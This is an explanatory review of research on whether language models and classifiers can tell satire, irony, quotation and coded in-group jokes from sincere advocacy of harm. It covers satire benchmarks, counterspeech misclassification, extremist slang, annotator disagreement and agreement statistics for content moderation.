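With large language models, a developer can now skip the training step. In **zero-shot** classification, the developer describes the task in a prompt and gives the model no training examples. The alternative is **fine-tuning**, or training an existing model further on labelled examples of the task. Smădu and colleagues compared the two in October 2026, and their test was probably harder than most earlier ones.

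They started with about 13,900 sentences from Romanian satirical and factual news sites. Human annotators had labelled each sentence separately, so a plain sentence in a satirical article need not count as satire. The dataset's makers had replaced the names of people, organizations and places with generic tags, to prevent a model from learning that a certain politician appears mostly in jokes. Smădu and colleagues then produced more than 600,000 versions that mix Romanian with English, German, French or Italian, as many Romanians abroad do. They used four methods:

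- replacing about half the words, chosen at random, with translations
- translating key phrases
- translating a grammatically complete part of the sentence
- asking a language model to write a mixed version.

The random method often produced sentences that no bilingual person would say. Human checkers therefore examined 715 versions of 50 sentences and kept 391 as a more trustworthy test set.

The table gives macro-F1 in percent. Someone guessing at random would get about 50.

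| Model and method | Romanian only | Mixed, full test set | Mixed, human-checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, zero-shot | 70.2 | 68.1 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5 mini, zero-shot | 71.3 | 69.5 | 59.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna, zero-shot | 68.1 | 67.0 | 58.1 |
| GPT-5, zero-shot | – | – | 61.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, zero-shot | – | – | 58.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol, zero-shot | – | – | 55.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, zero-shot | – | – | 59.1 |
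| Gemma 4 31B, fine-tuned | 78.3 | 77.5 | 72.6 |

Gemma 4 31B is a Google model that anyone can download and run, and the GPT models are OpenAI's. Mixing the languages barely hurt the better models. Fine-tuning raised Gemma's score by nine points on the full mixed set and eleven on the human-checked one, but asking it to reason step by step before answering lowered its score slightly on the full set and raised it slightly on the checked one.

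The last column is weak evidence that newer models are no better at satire than older ones, or that Gemma beats GPT-6. All 391 checked sentences are versions of the same 50, and a model that misjudges a sentence in one version will probably misjudge it in the others. With 50 independent sentences, a score near 60 percent has a standard error of about seven points, which is as large as the whole spread among the zero-shot models in that column. Smădu and colleagues found that Gemma's lead over GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol was statistically significant, but they were testing for variation between repeated runs, and more runs don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having so few sentences.

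The small sample may also explain why the capable models did so much worse on the checked set than on the full one. Smădu and colleagues suggest that these models were overreacting to patterns in the synthetic text. But GPT-5 mini scored only 60.1 on the same 50 sentences in their original Romanian, before anyone mixed in another language, so the sentences themselves seem to have been hard, at least for that model.

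The benefit of fine-tuning is better supported, because it also appears on the full test set, which derives from more than 2,000 original sentences. But the comparison with OpenAI's models is uneven, since Smădu and colleagues did not have the budget to fine-tune those. The test sentences also come from the same dataset as the training sentences, so some of Gemma's gain may reflect the style of particular Romanian websites or the labelling habits of particular annotators, even with the names removed. Nobody has shown that the fine-tuned model would keep its lead on satire from elsewhere. The study included no Claude or Gemini model, so its results can't establish the best performance current systems can achieve.

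For safety, the direction of a classifier's errors matters more than its average score. On the plain Romanian sentences, GPT-5 mini mistook 28 percent of the factual sentences for satire and missed 28 percent of the satire. GPT-6 Luna mistook 47 percent of the factual sentences for satire and missed only 10 percent of the satire. Their macro-F1 scores differ by three points, but a filter that let through whatever its classifier labelled satire would let through far more factual sentences with Luna. An older model, Gemma 3 27B, labelled 76 percent of the factual sentences as satire, and 98 percent when random words were in another language. It seems to have labelled anything odd as satire. A Romanian version of Llama got worse when it reasoned step by step, because it mistook colloquial phrases for satire.

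Masking names can also hide what makes a sentence satirical. One satirical sentence describes Germans in shock after a television station announced that one country's army had invaded another. With both countries masked, even a well-informed reader would struggle to tell whether this was a joke. Masking prevents a model from using names as a shortcut, but it also prevents it from using the kind of knowledge that the court's reasonable reader relied on in *Farah*. Showing only one sentence at a time has a similar effect. A low score on this benchmark could mean that a model is poor at recognising satire, or that the sentence doesn't contain enough information to identify it.

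### Explaining a joke that the model has been told about

Gupta and colleagues, also writing in October 2026, tested a different skill by giving models articles already known to be satirical and having them identify the target and explain how the satire worked. They used 500 articles from *The Onion* and 500 from the *Betoota Advocate*, an Australian satirical news site.

The method uses a distinction made by the literary critic Wayne Booth. The narrator of a text can differ from its implied author, whose values the text as a whole conveys. Swift's narrator recommends eating children, while the implied author is appalled. In one condition, the researchers prompted the model to name the type of unreliable narrator, state what the narrator presents on the surface and what the implied author really means, and explain how the gap creates the satire. The types included a naif who can't see that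 anything is wrong and a madman who is far too worked up about something trivial.

This prompt improved the explanations of four small models that anyone can download, in 16 of 17 comparisons. The literary theory may have contributed little to the improvement, because a prompt with the same four steps and none of the terminology usually helped even more. The models were still bad at identifying the target of the satire, with average marks of around 2 out of 5, and they often restated an article's invented characters and events as real. They also seemed biased towards particular types of narrator. Llama 3.1 8B labelled the narrator a naif in 354 of the 500 Australian articles, while Mistral 7B labelled the narrator a madman in 295 of the same 500.

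OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models did much better. On 100 *Betoota* articles, with the unreliable-narrator prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 4.14 out of 5 for identifying the target and Sol averaged 4.54. For the explanation, both averaged 5.00 with that prompt and at least 4.9 with the plain one. Neither model was tested on the *Onion* articles.

The perfect marks are somewhat suspect because the judge was another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which had no verified account of the real events behind the articles. Gupta and colleagues compared its marks with those of three human raters, but only for 50 answers from Llama, and the humans agreed poorly with one another about the quality of explanations. Still, the humans agreed well about targets, and the gap between 2 and 4.5 in the marks for the target is too wide to put down to arbitrary marking. A current model can probably work out what an article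 is mocking if it knows the article is satire.

That skill is closer to what a moderator needs than satire detection is, because a moderator wants to know which view the author holds. But the GPT-5.6 models never had to decide whether the narrator was the author. Given a sincere manifesto and the same prompt, a model may well invent an implied author who disagrees with the manifesto.

### Dark humour and subtle satire

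Most of the articles in these collections are about politics, celebrities and daily life. Two datasets come closer to jokes about death and harm.

Kasu, Rehman and colleagues (2025) collected 4,379 memes from Reddit for *D-HUMOR*. Three trained students labelled whether each meme contained dark humour and, if so, its target and severity. They agreed fairly well on whether dark humour was present. One target category covers violence and death, but it includes only 207 memes.

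The best system for recognising dark humour in memes reached 75.0 percent accuracy. It combined the picture, its text and an explanation written by Qwen-2.5-7B, a vision-language model. After drafting the explanation, Qwen was prompted to imagine it was the meme's author and correct anything the draft had got wrong about "your intended humor". The explanations clearly helped, since one of the overall scores fell from 74 to 67 without them. However, the intent they describe is Qwen's guess, because nobody asked the people who made the memes.

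Without training, the models did much worse. Qwen by itself got 64.3 percent right. Another vision-language model, LLaVA-1.6, got 45.3 percent, the same as the proportion of dark memes in the test set. It had apparently called every meme dark, which would also produce its macro-F1. Calling every meme harmless would have scored 54.7 percent.

The labels separate dark jokes from lighter ones, so even a perfect score would not show whether anyone meant what the jokes said. If a neo-Nazi had written one of the memes as a joke but meant it, the correct label would still have been "dark humour".

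Kasu, Biradar and Saumya (2025), in *Deceptive Humor*, studied jokes that carry a false claim, such as the claim that China spread COVID-19 as a weapon. This resembles irony used as cover, because the joke makes readers less wary of a serious message. ChatGPT-4o wrote all 9,000 comments, in English and four Indian languages, and each comment has a satire level from 1 (subtle) to 3 (blatant). The best model assigned the right level to only 42.2 percent of the test comments, compared with about 37 percent for always choosing the most common level.

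In one mistake, the model chose 1 for a comment that nudity seemed to be the new way to boost immunity, where the human label was 3. Kasu and colleagues attribute this to the satire being indirect. Their examples suggest that the models relied on obvious exaggeration to identify strong satire, and so underrated a deadpan remark. If that is right, Swift's gentleman, whose tone is always reasonable, would be hard for them to recognise as satire.

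The labelling explains some of the low scores. The training comments carried the machine's own labels, whereas five people labelled the test comments, and the human and machine labels agreed only modestly. Even a model that learned the training labels perfectly would therefore have got many test comments wrong. The models were also small, with at most about three billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. ChatGPT did not believe the false claims it was asked to joke about, so the dataset can show what such jokes look like but contains no comments from sincere believers.

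A third test shows that models can notice that a text has a hidden meaning and still fail to identify it. For *Drivel-ology*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,200 examples of what they call "nonsense with depth". In one, the speaker admires Che Guevara's anti-capitalism so much that they have bought all his merchandise. The best model tested, DeepSeek-V3, could tell such remarks from proverbs, famous quotations and pure nonsense 82 percent of the time. The models then had to choose the underlying meaning from five candidates, with "none of the above" as a sixth option. The best score was 27 percent, compared with about 17 percent for guessing. These models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better, but the gap is a reason not to treat detection scores as a measure of understanding.

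### Satire against news is a different task

The Romanian benchmark, like Burfoot and Baldwin's original task, tests whether a classifier can tell satire from factual news. A safety filter has to tell satire from sincere advocacy of harm, and a classifier that excels on the benchmark could be useless for that.

Suppose a classifier labels a text as satire whenever it makes an outrageous proposal. Its developers test it on 100 satirical articles and 100 news agency reports. It labels 90 of the articles and 10 of the reports as satire, so it is right 90 percent of the time. Then they replace the reports with 100 sincere manifestos calling for extermination. These also make outrageous proposals, so the same classifier might well label 90 of them as satire, and its accuracy would fall to 50 percent.

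There is some evidence that real classifiers have this weakness. Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2026), in *WISE*, note that classifiers trained to separate satire from real news often pick out fake news as well. They have presumably learned to recognise invented or exaggerated stories, which satirists and liars both write.

Chhetri and colleagues tested whether models could tell satire from deceptive posts, where the main difference ought to be the author's intent. They used 20,000 Reddit post titles from the Fakeddit collection, half of them satirical and half misleading or manipulated, and fine-tuned ten small language models. The best, MiniLM, was right 87.6 percent of the time. But the titles average only 83 characters, which leaves authors little room to show their intent. Fakeddit also labels posts by the forum in which they appeared, so the models may have learned what each forum's titles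 look like. Chhetri and colleagues report that earlier systems mostly scored between the mid-70s and the low 80s on an older, much smaller collection in which the satire and the fake news were both about politics. The smaller size may explain the lower scores, but so may the shared topic, since the systems could rely less on subject matter to tell the two apart.

Even without shortcuts, fake news differs from sincere advocacy. A fake news writer wants readers to believe something the writer knows is false, whereas someone who writes a sincere manifesto believes it and may get every fact right while calling for a massacre.

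None of the benchmarks described here has a class for sincere advocacy of harm. The "factual" label in the Romanian dataset marks a sentence as not satirical. In one sentence with that label, the speaker asks what else people like them can do except "hit people on the head on the street". The annotators did not have to decide whether the speaker was confessing to violence, recommending it or complaining.

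These scores therefore can't show whether current models would succeed at separating satire from advocacy. GPT-5.6's explanations of *Betoota* articles give some reason for optimism, but GPT-6 Luna mistook some factual sentences for satire, and people who use irony as cover rely on that kind of error.

Developers can limit how much depends on a classifier's judgement that a text is satire. *FakeSpotter* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) describes a tool that estimates how likely a text is to be misinformation that will spread. A language model scores the text on 19 features, including irony. A high irony score raises a separate caution index, so that users interpret the result more carefully, but doesn't change the risk estimate. A filter for advocacy of harm could work similarly, sending possible jokes to a human reviewer instead of letting them through. Authors could then no longer get past the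 filter just by adding a laughing emoji, but human review would cost money.

A benchmark for the task itself would need satirical and sincere calls for mass death, matched for subject, length and place of publication so that a classifier couldn't rely on any of these. Its labels would have to come from evidence outside the text, such as interviews, confessions or a leaked style guide. Testing the classifier on each text with and without the author's history would also measure how much the history helps.

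Performance art would be hard to label. The woman outside the railway station has never said whether she means it, so a researcher who labelled her "satirical" or "sincere" would be guessing. Either label would also be a guess for part of Korda's slogan. An accurate dataset would mark such cases as unresolved and give credit to a classifier that also marked them that way.

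## How systems judge whether a text endorses the harm it mentions

Some people write about massacres because they want one, and others because they are appalled that somebody has called for one. A system that judges such a text has to identify the harm it mentions and, separately, what the author thinks of that harm. A word list can only help identify the harm.

Imagine a feud between a hill town and the people of the valley below, whom the townspeople call lowlanders. Four posts appear online:

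| Post | Kind of text | Does the author want the killing? |
|---|---|---|
| "The lowlanders should all be drowned." | Endorsement | Yes |
| "Our mayor thinks the lowlanders should all be drowned. He has to resign." | Quotation to condemn | No |
| "The lowlanders should all be drowned, once they've finished mending my roof." | Parody | No |
| "The lowlanders should all go swimming lol" | Coded in-group joke | Yes |

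The swimming post comes from a forum whose regulars use "go swimming" to mean drowning, and its author is serious. A filter that searches for "drowned" misses this post and flags the other three, producing two false positives and one false negative. A more careful reader can clear the mayor's critic because of the call to resign, and the parodist because the speaker wants the roof finished first, but still cannot tell from the wording alone what "go swimming" means.

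Authors can also endorse violence in different ways. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) includes a prompt for sorting German social media posts, with separate labels for authors who want to commit violence themselves, those who urge others to, and those who glorify it. The only other label is for posts that say nothing about violence at all, so the mayor's critic doesn't strictly fit any of them.

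### Using words and mentioning them

Philosophers distinguish between **using** words and **mentioning** them. Someone who writes that bananas have a peel is using the word "bananas" to talk about fruit, while someone who writes that "bananas" has seven letters is mentioning it. Quoting what another person said about bananas is also mentioning. In the example, the first author uses the sentence about drowning and the mayor's critic mentions it. Parody is harder to classify, but Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson argued in 1981 that irony is also a kind of mention, in which speakers echo a view to show what they think of it.

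The distinction matters most for counterspeech, in which people answer hateful or false posts and often repeat part of them. Bernard (2025), in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, reports on a September 2025 conference talk by the computer scientist Kristina Gligorić. She said that language models, including the newest commercial ones, typically failed to tell counterspeech from the speech it opposes in at least 15–20 percent of cases.

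In the older, published study, *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their results explain how such a figure can arise but not how later models performed. They collected 1,826 pairs, each with a hateful or false statement and a reply opposing it. The longest run of words that a reply shared with its statement averaged between three and four.

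The researchers first asked the models whether each text used the harmful language or mentioned it. GPT-4 misclassified mention as use in 20 percent of the replies to hate and 23 percent of the replies to misinformation. Then they asked whether each text was itself hateful or misinformation, and GPT-4 wrongly flagged only 9 and 10 percent of the replies, respectively. A model can evidently misclassify mention as use and still correctly classify a post as harmless, so the figure from the talk may overstate how much counterspeech a platform would delete. The two errors were related, though. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16 percent of the replies it had misclassified as use, and 5 percent of the others.

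GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12 percent of the replies to hatred of Jews but only 1 percent of the replies to hatred of women, which suggests that it was reacting to the name of the group. Among the replies to misinformation, it wrongly flagged 25 percent of those with quotation marks and 10 percent of those without, even though quotation marks are the standard sign of mention. It made fewer mistakes when a reply called the claim fake or a lie, so it was more likely to misread calmer corrections.

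Gligorić and colleagues then wrote a prompt that explained the distinction, gave examples and told the model to reason step by step. GPT-4's false positive rate on replies to hate fell from 8.9 to 1.6 percent, while the share of hateful posts it caught fell from 80.0 to 77.6 percent. On 1,000 replies and 1,000 hateful posts, GPT-4 with the new prompt would wrongly flag 73 fewer replies but miss 24 more hateful posts.

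People can also endorse a text while pretending only to mention it. Someone who wants to circulate a manifesto can post all of it under the heading "Disgusting, look what I found". Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that speakers can hide their intentions this way, and a model that has learned to treat mention as harmless may be more likely to miss such posts.

### Codes that outsiders can't read

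Close readers can usually tell the attitude of counterspeech, but some groups use language that excludes outsiders. De Kock, Riabi and colleagues (2026) studied such groups in *IYKYK* (short for "if you know, you know"). They collected 19.4 million posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynist one, and tested eight models on six tasks.

In one post, a forum member used slang to describe a film in which ordinary people kill themselves and some incels commit mass murder. Llama 3.3, a Meta model from 2024, translated the term for suicide as forming romantic relationships and the phrase for mass murder as experiencing "extreme emotional distress or rage". A moderator who relied on this translation would not have known that the post mentioned killing.

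The best models recognised the groups' slang with an F1 score of 80 percent for Incels and 64 percent for Stormfront. Incels members build many words from the same few stems, and without those words the best Incels score fell to 71 percent. Llama correctly explained 45 percent of the Incels terms when given only the word and a definition of in-group language, and 90 percent when given full instructions and ten posts containing the word. With ten posts, it explained only 74 percent of the Stormfront terms, perhaps because members there rely more on acronyms and symbols, which are hard to guess from the surrounding words. Ten posts that joke about swimming after news of a flood would probably reveal the hill town's code.

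The researchers also tried **domain adaptation**, which means training a general model further on unlabelled text from the field where it will be used. They trained a small multilingual model to fill in missing words in about nine million Incels posts, then fine-tuned it to rate how radical a text was. Its macro-F1 rose from 56.9 to 62.1 percent, even though the texts it rated came mainly from jihadists and the far right. The model still made many errors, but the improvement suggests that extremist groups share some habits of language.

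Newer models probably know more of this slang, though the forums keep inventing more. Knowing it would still not show what an author endorses. The experts who labelled the words asked whether seeing a word in a neutral setting would make them more inclined to think the writer belonged to the group. That test identifies members, who also discuss harmless things. For example, another post in the study uses dense slang to recommend going to the gym.

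Outsiders can also read hatred into language that insiders use with affection. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight systems on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted communities have partly reclaimed. Agreement between the systems and community members, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt helped four systems and made two worse. One of the four, Google's ShieldGemma, improved mainly because it became more lenient about everything.

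Explaining a distinction worked better for Gligorić and colleagues, probably because the replies they studied contained the evidence needed to apply it, such as the call for the mayor to resign. A text with a reclaimed slur often doesn't show who is speaking. The community members had been told to assume the author was one of them. A system that doesn't make this assumption could reasonably reach a different verdict, so part of the low agreement may come from missing information.

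### The same sentence in seven systems

How a post is judged can also depend on which company's software the platform has bought. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran about 1.3 million artificial sentences through seven systems, including moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective, and general models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To make the hostile sentences, they combined each of 125 groups with the same insults and, in most cases, the same incitements to act, so that they could compare how the systems treated different groups without differences in wording affecting the results.

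Perspective gave hostile sentences an average score of 0.51, and Mistral's moderation service gave them 0.94. For hostility towards "woke people", OpenAI's service averaged 0.42 and Mistral's 0.94. But the scores aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's service seemed to flag a sentence at about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63. OpenAI would therefore flag a sentence it scored at 0.5, while Mistral would clear a sentence with the same score. Two very different scores might also lead to the same verdict.

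The systems also scored positive sentences differently. Mistral's service scored praise of Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes count the high scores as false positives because the sentences are positive. That seems doubtful, since praising the Klan comes close to endorsing what it did. A platform that bans the glorification of violent groups would want to catch such praise. However, if the Klan's name alone produced Mistral's high scores, the service might also flag a museum's account of the Klan's crimes.

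Nobody sincerely wrote these sentences, so the study can show that the systems disagree but not which of them judged an author correctly. Its templates also leave out coded language. Developers have since replaced most of the models, and the new ones may agree more often.

### Rules that depend on intent

Other companies besides Meta have rules that depend on the author's intent. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) compares such rules with the tools for enforcing them. In May 2024, X's policy on violent groups covered those that "deliberately target humans". TikTok's definition of hate speech covered content that "intends to or does attack" people over protected traits, so either intent or effect was enough.

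Wang, Koneru and colleagues reviewed 42 papers that introduced datasets of abusive content. Only 20 mentioned intent when describing how annotators labelled the texts, and only 15 gave annotators any context, such as the surrounding conversation or the author's profile. Among 168 papers about detection systems, the most common contextual information was data about users, which just 16 papers used. One older classifier, ToxicBERT, flagged "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again" as a threat.

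The review ends in early 2024, before many platforms had moved to language models that can read a rule and a conversation together. But newer models still can't consider a conversation they aren't given, and some developers leave context out on purpose. In *Beyond the pale*, a study of extremist speech in training data, the prompt includes the instruction "Ignore source or author". Yet one of the prompt's three definitions of extremism concerns whether the author believes their own group can succeed only through hostile action against another.

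### Adding the thread, the pictures and the account

The simplest way to add context is to put the earlier comments above the post in the prompt. The reply "Exactly" looks harmless on its own, but it endorses mass killing if the comment above it is "The lowlanders should all be drowned."

*Multi-Modal Discussion Transformer* (Hebert, Sahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a more elaborate system for finding hate speech on Reddit. One network processes the text of each comment, another processes any picture, and the two exchange a compressed summary. A third network then passes information between the comments in the thread.

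To do this well, the system needs to know how the comments are related. It counts the steps up the thread (u) and down it (d) that lead from one comment to another, and turns the two counts into one number:

(u + d)(u + d + 1) / 2 + min(u, d)

Suppose two people reply to the same comment. Getting from one reply to the other takes one step up and one step down. Getting from either reply to the comment two levels above it takes two steps up. Both paths are two steps long, but the formula gives 4 for the other reply and 3 for the earlier comment, so the system can learn to treat them differently.

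The full system had an F1 score of 0.877, compared with 0.858 for a text-only model that saw single comments from the same dataset. On one set of 2,717 test comments, the full system made 327 errors and the text-only model made 385. The full system corrected 161 of the text-only model's mistakes but made 103 new ones. In one of the new mistakes, a mostly harmless thread led it to label a hateful comment as not hateful.

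The system did best when each comment could draw only on others up to five steps away. With no limit, its F1 fell to 0.855, slightly below the text-only model's. Without pictures, F1 fell to 0.828. Hebert and colleagues kept only discussions that contained pictures, so their results may overstate how much pictures would help elsewhere.

Other studies have found similarly uneven gains from context. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) lists earlier work in which adding titles, usernames or previous comments raised F1 by two to six points, and other work in which generic context made no difference or worsened results. In *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen, 2026), which used English and Danish comments, context raised the best average F1 only from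 81.6 to 82 percent.

These averages may understate the value of context, because most posts are easy to judge without it. If only 5 posts in 100 depend on the thread, a system that uses the thread perfectly can improve its accuracy by at most five percentage points. Those five posts could still include most of the coded jokes.

An account's history might help more with coded jokes. Wang, Koneru and colleagues suggest retrieving an author's relevant past activity when a new post arrives. A typical system stores each old post as a list of numbers, finds the posts whose lists are closest to the new post's, and adds those posts to the model's prompt. For the swimming joke, it could find that the same author wrote "time for a swim" under three reports of people drowning.

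Lane, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism*, propose tracking a person's statements over time. They tested the idea on 839 quotations from terrorists, extremists, campaigners and politicians on Wikiquote, a collection of notable quotations. Their classifier detected attitudes associated with extremism 81 percent of the time and with terrorism 97 percent of the time. But people quoted on Wikiquote have usually made their views plain, so these results are weak evidence of how well the classifier would work on an anonymous user's jokes.

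### What the extra context costs

A platform that judges one joke by its author's history has to search years of posts that the author wrote for other readers. A system that tracked Daniel Park's forum posts might have raised an alarm before the Palm Springs bombing, but it would have had to track the forum's other regular users too.

When de Kock and colleagues added example posts to the prompt for recognising slang, most models found more of the real slang but also mislabelled more ordinary words as slang. They think this may be because the prompt said that the posts came from an extremist forum. The same bias could affect a journalist or former member with an account there, whose membership alone could count against them. The researchers warn that people could use such tools for unjust profiling or pre-emptive prosecution, and they share their data and models only with verified researchers.

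People can also forge context. A cropped screenshot can remove the second sentence of the post by the mayor's critic, leaving only the call to drown people. Someone who expects a platform to check their history can first spend a few months posting about harmless topics such as gardening. The mistake that Hebert and colleagues' system made with a harmless thread suggests that friends could hide a call for violence under bland replies. Opponents could also make a parody look sincere by filling its thread with genuine hatred.

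### Whether anyone can read intent from a text

Wang, Koneru and colleagues hold that systems can't reliably determine a person's state of mind from their words. If so, a rule that depends on intent seems impossible to enforce automatically.

One reply is that a moderator needs only a probability. Suppose that 1,000 accounts post the swimming joke and 100 of them mean it. Of those 100, 60 have used the code before, compared with 45 of the 900 who don't mean it. Then 57 percent of the 105 accounts with that history are serious, compared with about 4 percent of the rest. A moderator can use the history to decide which posts to look at first, even though it doesn't prove what anyone was thinking.

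This works only if sincere authors tend to leave different records from other authors, so it wouldn't help with the woman outside the railway station. A platform would also need to replace these invented figures with real ones, which would require finding out what a large sample of authors meant.

Platforms could collect some of this evidence by asking users about their purpose before they post, as Wang, Koneru and colleagues suggest. Users can lie in their answers, but one who posts after a warning that others may read the post as a threat can't easily claim to have been unaware of that risk, and such awareness matters under *Counterman*.

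A platform can also ask how a reasonable reader would take the post, which doesn't require knowing the author's mind. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) splits the judgement about hate speech into ten yes-or-no questions for a language model, including whether the text endorses hateful content or merely quotes or satirises it. A small decision tree then combines the answers. The method did worse than fine-tuned models on the datasets those models were trained on, but its performance held up better on other datasets. A human reviewer can also see which answers led to the verdict.

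The platform still has to decide which reader's interpretation to use. An ordinary reader would take the swimming post as a suggestion to go for a swim, so relying on that interpretation would protect people who use irony to hide what they mean. A reader who knows the forum's code would recognize their meaning, but might also suspect a lifeguard who thinks more lowlanders should learn to swim.

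## Why annotators disagree and what can be done with their disagreement

Suppose a developer asks five people whether the person who posted "The lowlanders should all go swimming lol" really wants anyone dead. Three say no, because they see only a suggestion to go for a swim. The fourth knows the forum's code and says yes. The fifth also says yes, but only because he was hurrying and pressed the wrong button. The vote is three to two for "harmless", and the two minority votes match only by accident.

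### Three causes of a split vote

Annotators sometimes disagree because they press the wrong button, get tired, misread the instructions, or rush through a job that pays by the item. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, cites a 2025 study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time across four language tasks.

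Annotators who are equally careful and have the same information can also disagree because they have different thresholds. Two people may both notice the "lol" and find it slightly suspicious, but one calls the post sincere on that evidence while the other wants more.

Annotators can also disagree because their background knowledge or values differ. The annotator who recognised the forum's code, for example, had knowledge the others lacked. Xu and Jurgens describe research in which community insiders labelled gang-related language differently from academics. In another study, annotators' moral values affected what they found offensive more than their region or culture did.

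A developer would want to handle disagreement differently depending on its cause. Careless labels should be discarded. Where annotators apply different thresholds, the developer can choose one. Where only one annotator understands a coded reference, that annotator's label should probably override the others. But a dataset that records only that two out of five annotators chose a label doesn't show why they disagreed.

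### Agreement and chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which annotators give the same label, but this can be flattering. In an invented example, two annotators read the same 100 posts:

| | B says sincere | B says satire |
|---|---|---|
| A says sincere | 10 | 10 |
| A says satire | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 80 posts. But each of them said "satire" 80 times, and two people who did that at random would be expected to agree on 68 posts: 64 that both called satire (0.8 × 0.8) and 4 that both called sincere (0.2 × 0.2). **Cohen's kappa** measures how far they got beyond chance, as a share of how far they could have got:

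κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

That level of agreement is fair at best on common scales. The 30 posts that at least one annotator called sincere matter most to someone building a filter, and the two annotators agreed on only 10 of them.

Kappa also depends on the mix of posts. If the annotators had agreed on 40 "sincere" posts and 40 "satire" posts, and had still disagreed on the other 20, with 10 in each direction, kappa would be 0.6 with the same number of disagreements. Anyone who compares kappas between datasets, or uses one to audit a pretraining filter, needs the counts too.

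### What authors meant and what readers saw

Annotators can agree with one another and still be wrong about what the author meant. Sarcasm researchers have studied this most. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) uses "intended sarcasm" for what the author meant and "perceived sarcasm" for what readers took the author to mean.

For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had already posted. The users had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrite it to say the same thing plainly. A linguist removed tweets with unconvincing explanations, which left 777 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 non-sarcastic ones. None had #sarcasm or a similar tag, so a search for those hashtags would have missed all 777 sarcastic tweets.

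Three readers then labelled a test set without seeing the authors' answers. Oprea and Magdy chose readers of the same gender and country to keep cultural differences small, and took the majority vote:

| | Readers said sarcastic | Readers said not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 |
| Author did not | 50 | 322 |

The readers missed 30 percent of the intended sarcasm, and 45 percent of the tweets they called sarcastic were not meant that way. Their F1 score was 0.62. The best classifier of the time reached 0.36, although similar models had scored up to 0.87 on datasets labelled by hashtags or by readers.

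These figures suggest that hiring more readers would not fix this. Kappa between pairs of readers was 0.36 to 0.39. If the readers' mistakes about the author's intent had been independent, that would imply a kappa of roughly 0.6 between any one reader and the author, and the majority should have done better still. The counts in the table give the majority only 0.51. The readers were apparently making many of the same mistakes, so a larger panel would mostly have given a more precise estimate of how readers take a tweet, without getting much closer to what the author meant.

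Classifiers seem to have the same difficulty. In *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, Jang and Frassinelli (2024) asked 188 people how they would reply to an imaginary friend or colleague called Steve in various situations, such as when he gives a watering can to someone who has no plants. The writers rated their own replies for sarcasm from 1 to 6, and four to six other people rated each reply. Three older language models learned the readers' labels better than the writers' every time. With the situation included in the input, BERT's F-score was 0.73 on readers' labels and 0.68 on writers'. Jang and Frassinelli suggest that a model, like a reader, has only outward cues to go on. Part of the gap might also come from averaging, since each reader label came from several people and each writer label from only one.

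Author labels depend on the author being honest. This hardly matters for tweets about quitting cigarettes, because someone who joined a paid survey had little reason to lie about an old joke. But a forum user who adds a laughing face to a call for extinction would label it "joke" every time.

### Three Yoruba speakers

*Yor-Sarc* (Jimoh, De Wille and Nikolov, 2026) provides an unusually clear case of annotators applying different thresholds. Three native speakers of Yoruba each labelled the same 436 texts from news and social media, and marked 41.06, 45.87 and 30.96 percent of them as sarcastic. When the researchers talked to them afterwards, they found that all three had recognised the same signs of sarcasm but differed in how much evidence they wanted.

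The three annotators agreed well by the usual standards. They all gave the same label to 363 texts, and kappa between pairs ranged from 0.67 to 0.87.

The disagreements ran almost entirely in one direction. The label totals and agreement rates imply that the most generous annotator called 67 texts sarcastic that the strictest did not, and that the reverse happened only twice. (Jimoh and colleagues give these counts as 42 and 27, but the two annotators' totals would then differ by 15 texts, and they differ by 65.) Careless mistakes would have gone both ways, whereas missing knowledge could produce a one-way pattern, because someone who doesn't get a reference will tend to miss sarcasm rather than see too much of it. However, the conversations afterwards are evidence against that explanation.

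The dataset's official label for each text is the majority vote. When annotators differ mainly in their thresholds, the majority vote follows the middle annotator, and here it differs from that annotator's labels on only 4 of the 436 texts. If the researchers had hired a second strict annotator instead of the generous one, the share of texts officially labelled sarcastic would probably have fallen to roughly a third, without anyone reading any text differently. Jimoh and colleagues also publish the split votes, so a developer can choose another threshold.

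### Country, age and gender

A **perspectivist** dataset keeps every annotator's label, usually with some information about the annotator, because its makers think different readings are worth modelling. *EPIC*, by Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues, describes one for irony. They collected 3,000 short exchanges from Twitter and Reddit and recruited annotators from Australia, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The 74 annotators whose work they kept supplied 14,172 labels, usually five per exchange. Annotators disagreed on about two-thirds of the exchanges.

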